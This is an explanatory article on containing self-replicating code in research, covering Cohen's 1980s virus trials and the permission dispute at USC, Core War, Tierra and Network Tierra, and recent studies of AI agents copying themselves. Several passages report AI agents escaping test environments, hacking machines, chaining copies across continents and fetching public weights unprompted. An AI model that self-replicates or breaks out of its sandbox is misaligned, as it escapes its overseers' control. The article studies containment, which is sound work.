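# Containment of self-replicating code in research: practices and record

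## What self-replicating code is and what it means to contain it

Self-replicating code is a program that makes working copies of itself, on one machine or across many. Computer viruses and worms are the familiar kinds. Researchers have also written such programs on purpose since the 1950s to study evolution, play games, learn how viruses spread and, since 2023, find out whether AI systems can copy themselves to other computers. Containment means the measures meant to keep the copies inside a boundary the experimenter has chosen. Unlike an ordinary misbehaving program, which does its damage where it runs, a single copy that escapes can make more copies outside the boundary.

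### How a program copies itself

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself without an endless description. A self-copying program seems to need one because it must contain a full description of itself, and that description is part of the program, so it would have to be described too, and so on. The book chapter *From Idea to Reality* explains that his design was a machine with an information tape, which it used in two ways. A building unit read the tape as instructions and built a new machine from them. A copying unit duplicated the tape without interpreting it, and the duplicate went into the new machine. Any change to the tape passes to the offspring, so such machines can also evolve.

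Self-copying is easier on an actual computer, because a program is stored as a file and any program that can copy files can copy that one too. In *Virology 101*, the Bell Laboratories programmer Douglas McIlroy remarked that almost everybody already has a self-reproducing program in the file-copy command, which can be applied to itself. He concluded that viruses are "a corollary of universality", because they follow from a computer being programmable and keeping programs and data in the same store, whatever the hardware or operating system. A computer that could not run self-copying code would no longer be general-purpose, so an experimenter who needs a general-purpose computer has to limit where the copies go and where they will run.

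### Viruses, worms, digital organisms and AI agents

A virus copies itself into other programs and runs when they run. In *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, Spafford (1994) put the typical size at 200 to 4,000 bytes. A worm copies itself from machine to machine over a network and needs no host program. Fred Cohen, whose 1983 classroom demonstration gave the computer virus its name, defined the term more broadly, and Spafford complained that the definition included compilers and text editors.

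A digital organism is a self-copying program that mutates and evolves inside a virtual machine. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own memory and sometimes its own instruction set (the basic commands a processor can execute). The best-known digital organisms come from Tierra, an evolution experiment of the early 1990s. Spafford argued that computer viruses do not evolve in this sense, because programmers make all the changes. Because digital organisms mutate, the experimenter does not know in advance exactly what code must be contained.

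An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command line or a browser. To copy itself it has to move far more than a few thousand bytes. Its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, take up about 54 gigabytes for a model of 27 billion numbers at two bytes each. The harness has to go along as well: the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, required a running, separate copy with the same functions as the original, and broke the job into four steps:

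- get access to the target machine;
- transfer the code and the weights;
- install and start the model;
- start the agent program that uses it.

In that definition, "separate" means that the copy must survive when someone switches off the original. This rules out an agent whose model sits on a company's server, because shutting down the server stops both the original and the copy.

Autonomous replication is an AI agent getting a working copy of itself running on another computer without human help. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) uses a wider concept, "autonomous replication and adaptation", which also covers the ability to earn money, turn it into computing power and change strategy when one fails. Autonomous replication can overlap with the category of computer worms. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan,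 Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that installs a language model only on captured machines with a suitable graphics processor. Copies on weaker devices send their questions to the stronger ones.

### Who has built replicators, and why

- 1953, artificial life (the name came decades later). Nils Aall Barricelli worked night shifts on the computer of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, filling a strip of memory with numbers that copied themselves to nearby positions. He wanted to know whether complex organs and properties could arise by evolution. He believed that he was producing evolution and not merely imitating it, and for that the numbers had to reproduce in earnest.
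- 1961, programming games. At Bell Laboratories Victor Vyssotsky proposed Darwin, in which players' programs fought over a section of an IBM 7090's memory while an umpire program tracked who held which cells. McIlroy, Morris and Vyssotsky (1971), in *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs*, recalled that play lasted until Morris wrote a species that adapted its attacks to its opponents' defences. The players wanted to see which strategy survived, and the way to find out was to run them all. The game's best-known descendant, Core War, dates from 1984.
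- The early 1980s, virus and malware research. John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox described useful worms in 1982, and Cohen's viruses followed a year later. Researchers here wanted to measure spread and test defences. Cohen and others proved that no program can detect every virus without error, which is one reason to run a specimen and watch what it does.
- 2023, AI evaluation. Kinniment and colleagues, at the testing organisation METR, gave four agents twelve component tasks, and the agents managed only the easiest. The purpose was early warning, since a system that can multiply outside human control is much harder to set limits on.

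METR's tasks stopped short of a live replicator. The argument for testing one is that tests of separate skills miss the failures between them. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had one model take over a deliberately vulnerable machine and hand the copying to a second agent. In runs where the model did not refuse, it gained full control 64% of the time, but the second agent found the model files only 26% of the time. A test of break-in skill alone would have overstated the danger. The same work also produced something component tests could not, a chain in which each new copy attacked the next machine, across four computers on three continents.

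### Escape, accidental release, uncontained experiment

In an escape, code crosses a boundary that somebody set up to hold it. OpenAI models under test in 2026 did this when they exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, an incident that Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) contrasts with Anthropic's, where a misconfigured test environment had left the internet open. (The OpenAI models were agents, not replicators, but the boundary failed in the same sense.)

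In an accidental release, people or their tools carry the code out without anyone intending it. Duff (1989) reported in *Experience with Viruses on UNIX Systems* that Bell Laboratories' automatic software distribution sent a program infected with his test virus to 45 other computers.

In an uncontained experiment, someone deliberately runs the code where no boundary exists. Robert Tappan Morris did so in November 1988, when he released his worm on the Internet. (His father was the Morris who won at Darwin.)

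Writers on the subject tend to call all of these escapes, and Duff himself wrote that his virus "escaped", but the remedies differ. A stronger barrier helps against an escape but not against a distribution system that copies files across it every night. The only remedy for an uncontained experiment is a person who can refuse permission. One episode can also fall into more than one category. Duff had planted his virus among colleagues' files on a working computer, so his experiment was uncontained before the accidental release made it larger.

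### Where a boundary can go

The lowest level at which self-replicating code can be contained is the instruction set. If a program consists of commands that only one simulated computer understands, a copy that ends up anywhere else cannot run. Spafford recommended custom environments like this for virus research and cited Core War as a precedent. The protection weakens as more machines can run the same instructions. Duff's virus could run only on VAX computers, but his laboratory had many of them, so this limit gave little protection there.

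The program's own code can limit how many copies it makes and where it looks for targets, and set when it must quit. It can also include a stop signal, a command prepared in advance that halts every running copy. Guan and colleagues built containment features into their worm and left out tools for hiding it. Such limits can have bugs like any other code, and if the program mutates, they can mutate too.

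Containment extends beyond the program to the machine and its disks. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment in which untrusted code or an AI agent runs, and an air gap is the absence of any network connection between a machine and the outside. Duff's ideal test machine was one whose owner could disconnect it from all communications and wipe and reload its storage. Storage matters as much as network connections because a virus can sit in any writable storage, including backups.

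A network boundary lets the machine communicate within set rules. Malware often does little without an internet connection. *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments*, by Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues, therefore advises researchers to consider allowing one while redirecting spam and infection attempts and suppressing attacks that flood other sites.

The people who hold the code, approve a run or watch it are also a boundary. METR had human overseers check agents' actions before they could affect the outside world. In Darwin, people did much of the enforcement. The programs ran directly on the 7090, with no interpreter to check them, and the players relied on circulating everyone's code after each round. McIlroy, Morris and Vyssotsky guessed that running without an interpreter made the game 20 or 30 times faster, an early example of users giving up a boundary for speed.

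AI agents weaken containment at some of these places more than at others. The instruction set offers little containment, because an agent can work out how to use whatever computer it finds. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that a model of nine billion parameters could get a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Blocking the outward transfer of weights does not help much either if the weights are public. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent, unprompted, downloaded the weights from the public repository Hugging Face instead of copying them from its host. Containing a model with public weights therefore means containing the running agent and whatever it can reach.

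### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new copies each copy produces. If R is 0.8, one original leads on average to 0.8 new copies, those lead to 0.64, and so on, for an average total of 1/(1 − 0.8), or five copies, counting the original. If R is 2, the average number of new copies doubles each generation, from 2 in the first to 1,024 in the tenth. When R is below 1, the population dies out, but the total can still be large. At 0.99, the expected total is 100 copies. Because these totals are averages, a single outbreak can go well past them.

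R depends on both the code and its surroundings. In May 1987 Duff planted his virus in 14 people's directories, and seven weeks later it had barely spread. In September he planted it in 48 directories on his centre's busiest computer, inside a command that people actually used, and after eight days it was in 466 files on 46 systems.

R depends on how many machines a copy can reach as well as on its success rate. One model that Air and colleagues tested produced a working copy in 19% of its attempts on a single target. R would be 0.19 if each copy made one such attempt, and 1.9 if each copy made one attempt on each of ten equally easy targets. (Neither figure is a forecast, because the targets had one simple flaw each and no defences.) An experimenter can therefore push R below 1 by reducing the number of reachable machines, without changing the program.

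R measures growth per generation, so it doesn't show how fast the code spreads. Air and colleagues' chain made three hops in 2 hours 41 minutes. Zhou and Freeman expect that a replicator living on cheap household devices might need days to double. The slower replicator gives defenders more time, but it will not die out on its own if its R is above 1.

Researchers may want a high R inside the laboratory. Guan and colleagues' worm reached an average of 20.4 machines on an isolated network of 33, and a worm that barely spread would have taught them little. Safety depends on what R would be for a copy that escaped. A firewall makes escape less likely but doesn't change that R, whereas a private instruction set brings it close to zero.

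### The limits of the record

Nearly everything known about how these experiments went comes from the people who ran them, and many of them don't mention containment. Rossow and colleagues surveyed 36 academic papers from 2006 to 2011 that relied on running malware, and 71% described no security precautions. Some of those researchers surely took precautions but didn't report them. Paxson, a co-author of that survey, wrote more bluntly in a 2011 paper on a malware laboratory called GQ that researchers often treat containment superficially and sometimes ignore it. Because the two papers share an author, they are not independent evidence.

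The published record probably omits many experiments in which nothing got out, because they give researchers little to write about, and many failures that nobody noticed. Duff's figures suggest how easily a failure can go unnoticed. Of the 48 users whose directories he tampered with, four asked what was going on, and they accepted answers such as "I'll tell you later." Published accounts therefore cannot give a failure rate, since both the number of failures and the number of experiments are unknown. They are much better evidence of how containment fails, because the people who wrote them had usually spent days tracing the cause.

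Secondhand accounts also lose detail. Spafford wrote that all the mainframe viruses reported until then had come from serious researchers working "in controlled environments", and cited Duff's paper as his example. But Duff reported that cleaning the virus off the laboratory's machines took about two weeks.

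## Deciding whether to run a live replicator, and getting permission

Researchers can study how self-replicating code spreads by running the complete program, by running it with a person carrying out one step, or by measuring the conditions it would spread in without running a replicator at all. Fred Cohen did all three between November 1983 and August 1984, as a graduate student at the University of Southern California (USC). He recorded his precautions, which many later researchers did not, and fell out with several administrators over whether he could continue.

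### Five trials on a shared computer

Cohen wanted to offer other users a program that looked useful and would quietly give him control of their files. The idea came to him on 3 November 1983, in the computer security class of Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA encryption. Adleman later told WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, that he had replied, "You don't have to try it. It will obviously work." Cohen kept asking, so Adleman went to the chairman of the computer science department, who said, "Sure, why not?"

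Cohen also had no doubt that it would work. "The only question was how quickly," he said in an interview for ESET's *Antimalware Day*. Speed mattered because administrators have time to react to a virus that takes months to take over a computer, but not to one that takes minutes.

In *Experiments with Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) reported that he programmed a virus in eight hours and got permission to test it within a week. The test machine was a VAX 11/750 running Unix, used by the department's faculty, students and administrators. He put the virus in a new program that displayed the file system graphically, and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. Even people who knew about the attack caught the virus. In each of five trials he gained every right on the system in under an hour, with an average of under 30 minutes and a fastest time of less than five.

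Cohen's strongest precaution was to perform every infection by hand, so the virus could not spread on its own, however many programs were within reach. But this made his estimate of how fast a virus could spread less certain. A person works more slowly than a program that needs half a second per infection, but may also choose targets more cleverly, so an automatic virus might have been faster or slower than his figures. The trials showed more clearly that a virus could gain full control through the ordinary ways people on the machine shared programs, because Cohen had deliberately avoided exploiting software flaws.

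Cohen also had the virus leave traces, so that it could not spread without his noticing. As a result, the experiment could not show whether administrators would spot a virus built to leave none. The virus did no damage and only reported back, which did not limit what the experiment could show about spread. To stop other people from misusing the code, he kept it in separate encrypted pieces and used access controls for the infection process. These measures had little downside, but access controls do not restrict someone who has every right on the system, as Cohen did by the end of each trial.

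Cohen wrote in 1984 that he disinfected the files after each trial to make sure no user's privacy would suffer. Disinfection could not ensure this, because removing a virus prevents only later access and cannot undo the access the experimenter has already had. In the journal version, *Computer Viruses* (1987), he still described the disinfection but left out the remark about privacy. He also noted there that fully cleansing a system can mean throwing away its backups, but he did not say whether anyone had checked the backups from the USC trials.

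### A complete virus on an empty machine

Cohen's next virus ran on a Univac 1108 whose private owner asked to stay anonymous. The machine's operating system followed the Bell–LaPadula model, a set of military security rules that bar users from reading data above their clearance or writing data below it. These rules stop secrets from flowing down, but a program can still spread upward because everyone at a higher level can read what is written at the lowest.

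In March 1984 the computer's owners agreed in principle within hours, but the arrangements took until July. Cohen then had sole use of the computer for two weeks. It had one system disk, one terminal, one printer and accounts set up for the experiment. The virus made its first infection after 18 hours of work, and after 26 hours Cohen demonstrated it to about ten people, including administrators and security officers. They saw it spread from one user to another and move from a lower security level to a higher one.

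The dedicated machine kept the virus away from other people's work, which none of the precautions at USC had done. It also had no real users, so Cohen could not give a takeover time. The virus infected one file at a time and took about 20 seconds for each, though he thought it could take well under a second. He listed this among the shortcuts he took because he had so little time on a machine he had never used before, so it was only partly a precaution. It did let the audience follow each infection, and it kept the number of programs involved small.

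None of these losses mattered much, because Cohen was asking only whether the Bell–LaPadula rules allowed a virus to spread upwards. One example is enough to answer that, whether the machine is empty or busy.

### Measuring without a virus

In August 1984 Cohen got permission to add monitoring software to a VAX Unix system. It recorded how people shared programs, and from those records he calculated how far a virus would travel and how fast. There was no virus, so there was nothing to contain. He reported figures for two systems:

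| System | Where the virus starts | Accounts of this kind | Average number of users reached | Average time, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System accounts | 3 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 | Administrators | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Ordinary users | 4 | 5 | 18 |
| 2 | System accounts | 5 | 160 | 1 |
| 2 | Administrators | 7 | 78 | 120 |
| 2 | Ordinary users | 7 | 24 | 600 |

The times are measured from when the users log in. Cohen did not say whether the numbers of users count only direct transfers. If they do, each is a reproduction number for that kind of account, and only one of the six is as low as 1.

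A few people did the vast majority of the sharing, and several of them surprised the main administrator. A virus starting from a system account on the second machine would reach 160 users in about a minute, while one starting from an ordinary user would reach 24 in ten hours. That understates the danger, because a virus that reaches root, the Unix account with unlimited rights, controls the whole machine. Allowing for root, Cohen estimated the takeover time at about one minute.

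The live trials at USC had shown that an attack would succeed, but not which users to protect. The records showed that administrators tended to try new programs as soon as someone announced them, using the same accounts in which they kept commonly used system files. Cohen suggested that they use separate accounts for everyday work. He thought simple changes of procedure could slow an attack by several orders of magnitude without making the system less useful.

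The method also had weaknesses. The software missed some routes of infection, so its estimated times were too long. The calculation left out people with whom nobody had shared anything, although an announcement on the bulletin board could have led to their infection. Across the monitored systems, Cohen gave an average takeover time of 30 minutes, with a range from 30 seconds to 48 hours. The live average at USC had been just under 30 minutes. This agreement is encouraging, but some of it may be luck, because the machines were different and Cohen had done the USC infections by hand.

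The live virus at USC may not have been necessary. The part of the result that depended on real people was their readiness to run an unfamiliar program, and a harmless program that counted its users would have measured that too. The virus did give Cohen something to compare his calculations with. He admitted that the short takeover times had surprised him, so he might not have thought the measurements worth making without it.

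### The dispute over permission

After Cohen announced his results, the administrators at USC banned all further security experiments on their system. The ban covered two projects that involved no virus, one to add records that could help track viruses and one to strengthen passwords. Cohen then proposed trials on three other types of system and on a network that joined several of them, and offered to let systems programmers and security officers watch everything. His proposals were rejected after several months, and according to Cohen the security officer refused to read them. The administrators also refused to give him sanitised logs, which he could have analysed without touching a live system.

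Cohen attributed all this to fear. Dembart made the same point in *Security Article Extracts*, a press report from the autumn of 1984: "They'd rather be paranoid than progressive." Cohen argued that his attack needed no software flaw or special knowledge, so others could do it too. A novice had written a working prototype for one of the three systems in 20 hours without help. Cohen also argued that a ban would block only legitimate work, because trustworthy users would not launch attacks anyway and malicious users would ignore the rule. He added that people who cannot continue their work openly may do it illicitly.

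Adleman recalled that word had got out, other people had begun to think about what such programs could do, and the chairman wanted no more experiments on his computer. The chairman may have been afraid, but he could also have made a good argument for stopping. The whole department kept its work on that machine. Five times in a week, a student had held the power to read, change or delete all of it, and the people who tried out his new program had not agreed to this. The administrators also could not be sure afterwards that the machine was clean, since no program can detect every virus.

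Later events support part of Cohen's argument. *A History Of Computer Viruses* (Highland, 1997) recounts how viruses struck the University of Delaware, Lehigh University and the Hebrew University in Jerusalem in late 1987. A year later, Robert Tappan Morris released his worm without asking anyone. A ban on experiments at USC could not have prevented any of this, though more experiments there might not have either.

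Cohen's division of users into the trustworthy and the dangerous is the weak point of his argument, because it leaves out accidents. Duff meant no harm at Bell Laboratories, but his test virus still got out. A ban prevents accidents like his, so stopping trustworthy people has some benefit.

Cohen's own 1987 paper gives some support to his warning about illicit work. Its acknowledgements give only first names, because of the sensitivity of the research, and thank a group of people for, among other things, lending "covert support to the work". An administrator could take this as evidence that bans backfire, or as a reason not to trust a researcher who asks for permission.

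Some people objected even to talking about viruses. Jerry Lobel, manager of computer security at Honeywell Information Systems, told Dembart that a halfway decent programmer could work out how to make one in about half a day, and that if enough people heard of the idea, one of them would try it. Cohen answered that it was better for somebody friendly to do the experiment first and help with the defence. Lobel's estimate supports Cohen, because silence gives little protection when a virus is that easy to work out. The estimate gives less support to running more trials, since by then few people who had read Cohen's results needed another demonstration.

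The chairman's best argument, about other people's files, is a decisive reason not to run a sixth trial on the department's computer. It does not apply to a trial like the one on the Univac, where there were no other people's files, and it is only a weak objection to studying sanitised logs. The administrators may have had other reasons for refusing the logs, but Cohen's is the only account of that refusal.

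### What an approver should be able to answer

- What will this run show that a safer one would not? An empty machine is enough to show that something is possible, and existing records may be enough to estimate its speed. A live run among real users needs some further reason.
- Which steps could a person do by hand without spoiling the result? Testers of AI agents often go further and split replication into component tasks.
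- Whose work is on the machine, and can the approver speak for them? A chairman can lend out a department's computer, but that is not the same as consent from everyone who keeps files on it.
- Is the approver independent of the experimenter? Zandi (2014), in *Computer Virus*, an article for USC, wrote that Cohen tested his virus on a computer where he was a systems administrator. If that was the department's VAX, the administrators' consent that Cohen reported is worth somewhat less.
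- What could the code reach if it gained every right on the machine? The approver should assume that it will, and count only the barriers that would still stand.
- What does the permission cover? While he was negotiating over the three systems that he never got to use, Cohen was already testing prototypes that could infect files and cross from one user to another. He did not say where he tested them. The approver and the experimenter should agree beforehand whether prototypes count.
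- Who will clean up, and how will they know that they have finished? Reloading the machine from a copy made before the run is more convincing than disinfecting it file by file, and any backups made during the run need attention too.
- What result will end the series? After two or three takeovers in under an hour, another trial on the same machine would have had little left to show.

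## Running replicators on a simulated computer: Core War and Tierra

Fred Cohen waited four months to get two weeks on an empty Univac. Researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike systems to study life in general, could have an empty machine whenever they wanted because they ran their replicators on a virtual one, with an instruction set that no real processor uses. Thomas Ray, the biologist who built the best-known of these systems, claimed in *The Virtual Machine* (1996) that the method provides "absolute security". He was nearly right about his own organisms, but the reasons do not apply to AI agents.

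### From Darwin to Core War

Darwin, the 1961 Bell Laboratories game, had most of the same parts but no simulated computer. Its arena usually held 10,000 memory locations, and a program had to query the umpire about a location before attacking it or moving in. *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* records that the rules also forbade a program to look outside the arena or to use input and output. The machine did not enforce these rules, because no interpreter checked the programs. If a program jumped to the wrong place or destroyed cells illegally, its author lost the game. That penalty was enough for a few colleagues playing rounds of under a minute, but it would not restrain a program that changes by itself.

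Core War, which the computer scientist A. K. Dewdney introduced in *Scientific American* in May 1984, is a game in which programs fight on a simulated computer. Players write their programs, called warriors, in Redcode, a language that resembles real machine instructions but exists only for the game. The warriors are loaded into the Core, a circular memory that typically has 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. A referee program called MARS (Memory Array Redcode Simulator) executes one instruction from each warrior in turn. A warrior loses when MARS cannot execute its next instruction, so a common attack is to write plain data over the opponent's code. A common defense is for a warrior to copy itself elsewhere in the Core.

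In his follow-up column, *A Core War bestiary of viruses, worms and other threats*, Dewdney remarked that no computer comes equipped with Redcode, so players have to simulate it. His point was practical, and he offered guidelines for writing a simulator at $2 a copy, but the simulation also keeps the warriors contained.

### Why a warrior cannot run outside the simulator

A processor fetches a number from memory, looks up which operation the number stands for, and carries it out. The chip's designers fix the lookup table. A Redcode program is also a list of numbers, but only MARS has the table for them. Suppose that a warrior tries to copy one of its cells 100 places ahead:

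1. MARS reads an entry in a list that it keeps in its own memory. The real processor is executing MARS at this point, and the warrior is only something that MARS reads.
2. MARS looks up the entry and finds that it means "copy this cell to the one 100 places ahead".
3. MARS works out the destination. If that lies past the end of the Core, MARS continues counting from the beginning, so a copy aimed at cell 8,005 lands in cell 5.
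4. MARS changes the entry for that cell in its list and turns to the other warrior.

Because addresses wrap around, a warrior cannot refer to a location outside the Core. Redcode also has no instruction for opening a file or sending a message, so no sequence of Redcode instructions can do either.

On a computer without MARS, a copied warrior is a file of numbers that no program treats as instructions. If someone forced the processor to execute the file, it would interpret the numbers using its own instruction set, in which they mean different operations or none, and the program would almost certainly crash within a few steps. The simulator thus limits what a warrior can reach while it runs, and the private instruction set makes a stray copy useless on any computer without the simulator.

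Ideas can still spread outside the simulated computer. Two of Dewdney's readers in Brescia, Roberto Cerruti and Marco Morocutti, read the first column in translation and designed a virus that would spread on Apple II floppy disks and erase them after 16 rounds of copying. They decided not to build it or tell anybody about it, but they did tell Dewdney, who printed an outline of the design in *Scientific American*.

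### Tierra

Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wanted to start evolution inside a computer from a self-copying program and random errors. According to Levy's *Artificial life* (1992), Ray first planned to let programs in real machine code compete for the memory of an isolated personal computer, labelled "containment facility", with metal bars over its disk drive and serial port. The bars would make it harder for a copy to leave, but one that got out through carelessness or sabotage might run on other computers. Unlike the Morris worm, which had struck only a year earlier, Ray's organisms would evolve, and selection would favour those that were hardest to remove.

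In October 1989 Ray visited the artificial-life group at Los Alamos National Laboratory. According to Levy, Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer suggested that he simulate an imaginary computer and write the organisms in a language that worked only on that computer. Farmer and Belin (1990) wrote in *Artificial Life* that the organisms in an earlier system, VENUS, had "no possibility of escape" into the operating system, and that all responsible researchers in the field contained their work in this way.

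Ray remembered the visit differently. In *How I created life in a virtual universe* (1993), he wrote that most of the group doubted his plan because ordinary machine code is "brittle", meaning random changes nearly always break it. One of Dewdney's readers, Frederick Stahl, had tried evolving creatures on an IBM 650 but gave up after a sterile mutant ate the only fertile one. Ray presented the simulated computer as his way around brittleness. He probably wanted both to contain the replicators and to avoid brittleness, since *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray 1991) gives both reasons and calls the threat of evolved viruses the most urgent. The simulated computer also made Ray's experiment more likely to work, whereas Cohen had lost some information with nearly every precaution he took.

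Ray's simulated computer, Tierra, has only 32 instructions. Redcode has about ten, but each takes numbers as arguments, and Ray put the possible combinations at about 10<sup>11</sup>. In Tierra, a random change usually turns one valid instruction into another. Programs don't use numeric addresses. To jump, a program searches nearby memory for a short pattern that complements its own, much as molecules in a cell match by shape.

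Ray seeded the memory with a single organism, the ancestor, which was 80 instructions long. Of these, 48 did nothing except form the patterns. To reproduce, the ancestor

- finds its own beginning and end, and subtracts to get its length;
- asks Tierra's operating system for a block of memory of that length;
- copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time;
- executes a "divide" instruction, after which the copy has a simulated processor of its own.

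The whole cycle takes 839 instructions the first time and 813 after that. Two of the four steps depend on services that only Tierra provides, so even a machine that could execute the instructions could not complete the cycle without them. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that von Neumann's self-copying machine, by contrast, contained the mechanism that built its copies.

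Without a limit, the organisms would have filled the memory, which Ray called the soup, and locked up the system. The soup held 60,000 instructions. When it was about 80% full, a part of the operating system called the reaper began removing organisms from the top of a queue. Newborns joined at the bottom, and organisms whose instructions caused errors moved up. Once the reaper was active, deaths had to keep pace with births, so the reproduction number averaged about 1 however fast the organisms copied themselves. Mutation could not weaken this cap because it altered only the soup, and the reaper's code was stored elsewhere. A population cap written into a worm's own code could be altered if the worm mutates.

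Ray first ran Tierra on the night of 3 January 1990, on a Toshiba laptop in his bedroom. The laptop ran 12 million Tierran instructions an hour, so about 375 organisms would have filled the soup in about two minutes. Shorter and faster mutants soon displaced the ancestor, and then an organism of 45 instructions appeared, too short to copy itself. It was a parasite that used its neighbours' copying code, because Tierra stopped organisms from writing in each other's memory but not from executing what was there. Ray traced how such a parasite could arise from one flipped bit, which made an organism treat a pattern in its middle as its end, so its offspring lacked the code for copying.

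Ray later turned mutation off, expecting evolution to stop. It continued because faulty copying by parasites was moving pieces of code from one organism to another. He wrote of this discovery, "I was no longer in control." He could no longer control how the organisms changed, but they still could not leave the simulated computer, because every change produced a sequence of its same 32 instructions.

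Avida, a later system, uses the same method. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Avida places organisms on a grid, rewards them for solving logic tasks and gives each a private memory. The private memory prevents parasitism of the kind seen in Tierra.

### Tierra on a network

On a single computer, evolution in Tierra tended to stall because programs of 20 to 60 bytes that copied themselves quickly outcompeted more complex ones. By 1995 Ray was working at ATR, a research institute near Kyoto, and thought that a more varied environment would help. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) asked volunteers to run Tierra on thousands of computers so that organisms could migrate between them in search of idle processors.

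A private instruction set protects only computers that lack the simulator, so Ray gave up part of that protection by proposing to install the simulator on thousands of machines. Their safety would depend on how well the simulator limited what an organism could reach, and the simulator would now have a network connection.

Under the proposal, no organism would access the network directly. When one executed a send instruction, the simulator would pass the bits to another copy of Tierra, which would put them in its own simulated memory. Ray compared this to email. He argued that nobody controls the people who write messages, and some are malicious, but the messages cause no trouble because they are only data. If an organism asked for an address where no copy of Tierra was running, the system substituted the closest address where one was, according to the *Network Tierra FAQ*. MARS handles an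 address past the end of the Core in much the same way. Ray also promised hard limits on how much each organism could send. If traffic was still too heavy, he would penalize organisms for using the network so that they would evolve to use it less.

Sun Microsystems hired Tsutomu Shimomura, a security expert famous for tracking down the hacker Kevin Mitnick, to review the project. At a workshop that year, as Ray (1995), in *Security*, reported, Shimomura distinguished what a system should allow, what its designers think it does and what it really does. He then raised two problems, neither of which was escape:

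- *Hijacking.* The reserve would amount to a very large general-purpose computer. An outsider could design an organism that spread well and also did some unwelcome computation, such as cracking codes. Ray answered that wild organisms would outcompete one with such a burden, as the rain forest kills planted bananas. Some participants disagreed, and everyone accepted that an attacker could succeed by flooding the reserve from fake machines.
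- *Leaking.* Organisms could check how fast Tierra was running on a distant computer. Since Tierra ran on spare capacity, its speed might show when the computer's owner was at work.

The leak contradicted Ray's claim in his proposal that organisms would be unable to sense the presence of real machines. It was also hard to avoid, because an organism cannot forage for idle processors without some information about which ones are idle. The workshop participants decided to describe both risks in Tierra's documentation and let users judge. They unanimously dismissed escape as a scenario out of *Jurassic Park*.

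That verdict is weaker than it sounds. Ray drafted the workshop report himself, and the eight people whose comments he acknowledged do not include Shimomura, who had arrived without detailed knowledge of Tierra. Ray wrote in *A network experiment* (1995) that he had arranged for 130 workstations at seven institutions, mainly to give Shimomura something to probe, but that Shimomura did not want to do this during the workshop. The discussion therefore covered how Tierra should behave and how its designers thought it behaved, but did not establish how it actually behaved.

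Another participant in the project, Manor Askenazi, tried to hijack the reserve. He planned to release very fast replicators that would crowd out the wild organisms and then kill themselves, leaving room for organisms that carried useful programs. Ray (1996) reported in *Manor Askenazi's efforts to subvert Tierra* that Askenazi had not succeeded by June 1996, because the replicators evolved to stop killing themselves before the takeover was complete. This was good for the reserve, but it is a warning to anyone who plans to control an evolving replicator with a self-destruct instruction, since the copies that lose the instruction leave more offspring.

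The larger trials ran on about 150 machines in Japan, the United States, Belgium, England and Switzerland. In *Network Tierra*, Ray (1998) wrote that the organisms had no access to the disk or to memory outside Tierra's own block. The software ran at low priority and paused for ten minutes whenever someone touched the keyboard or mouse. To prevent organisms from staying on one machine, Ray introduced an "apocalypse", which killed everything on a machine at random intervals, so that only lineages that migrated survived. The organism that started these runs had ten cells, or parallel threads of execution. In *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms*, Ray and Hart (1999) wrote that two of the cells handled reproduction and eight gathered data.

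Ray was thus breeding replicators for their ability to spread between computers that other people were using. This would have been reckless with real machine code. His account of the trials mentions no escape, and his use of the apocalypse shows how much he trusted the simulator.

### What "absolute security" depends on

The simulator has to be correct. MARS's wrap-around works only if its programmer applied it to every instruction that uses an address. Tierra's simulator is written in C, which does not itself prevent writing past the end of an array, so one bug could let an organism overwrite the simulator. Evolution may be good at finding such bugs, because it produces millions of programs that nobody would think to write. The result would usually be a crash, since stray numbers would have to form working machine code by chance to do anything more. Shimomura's hostile outsider is a more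 serious danger than an evolved organism, because a person who designs an organism to exploit the bug can choose the numbers.

The simulated computer must also have no dangerous devices. In *Living Together*, Ray (1995) conceded that even confined organisms are not necessarily harmless and urged restrictions on the peripherals available to them. A private instruction set doesn't prevent this kind of harm, because if one of its instructions starts a motor, an organism can start the motor without leaving the simulator.

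Finally, no other program may treat the organisms' code as commands. This kind of mistake is easy to make. Ruth Lewart, one of Dewdney's correspondents, moved a teaching program to another time-sharing system. The program used ampersands to separate fields on the screen, but the new system read each ampersand as a command to start a background process. Those processes started more processes until nobody could log on or off, and the operators had to restart the mainframe. Ray's favourite examples of harmless data also soon looked dated. In 1995, the year of his network proposal, the Concept virus began to spread in Microsoft Word documents, using commands that Word allowed a document to carry.

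Tierran code meets this condition easily, because other programs don't need to interpret it and somebody would have to build one that did. Ray considered doing something close to that. He proposed to breed useful organisms into commercial software, "neuter" them so that they could not reproduce, and perhaps translate them into code that ran directly on the customer's machine. A translated organism would have no simulator around it and no private language, so safety would depend on the neutering alone. The reason to translate was speed, since each Tierran instruction took about 6,000 clock cycles on the real processor in Ray's laptop.

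### Whether ordinary machine code can evolve

Ray was also unworried because he thought ordinary machine code was too brittle to support evolution. If he was right, evolving viruses would be impossible with or without a simulator. But he admitted in *Living Together* that nobody had tested this.

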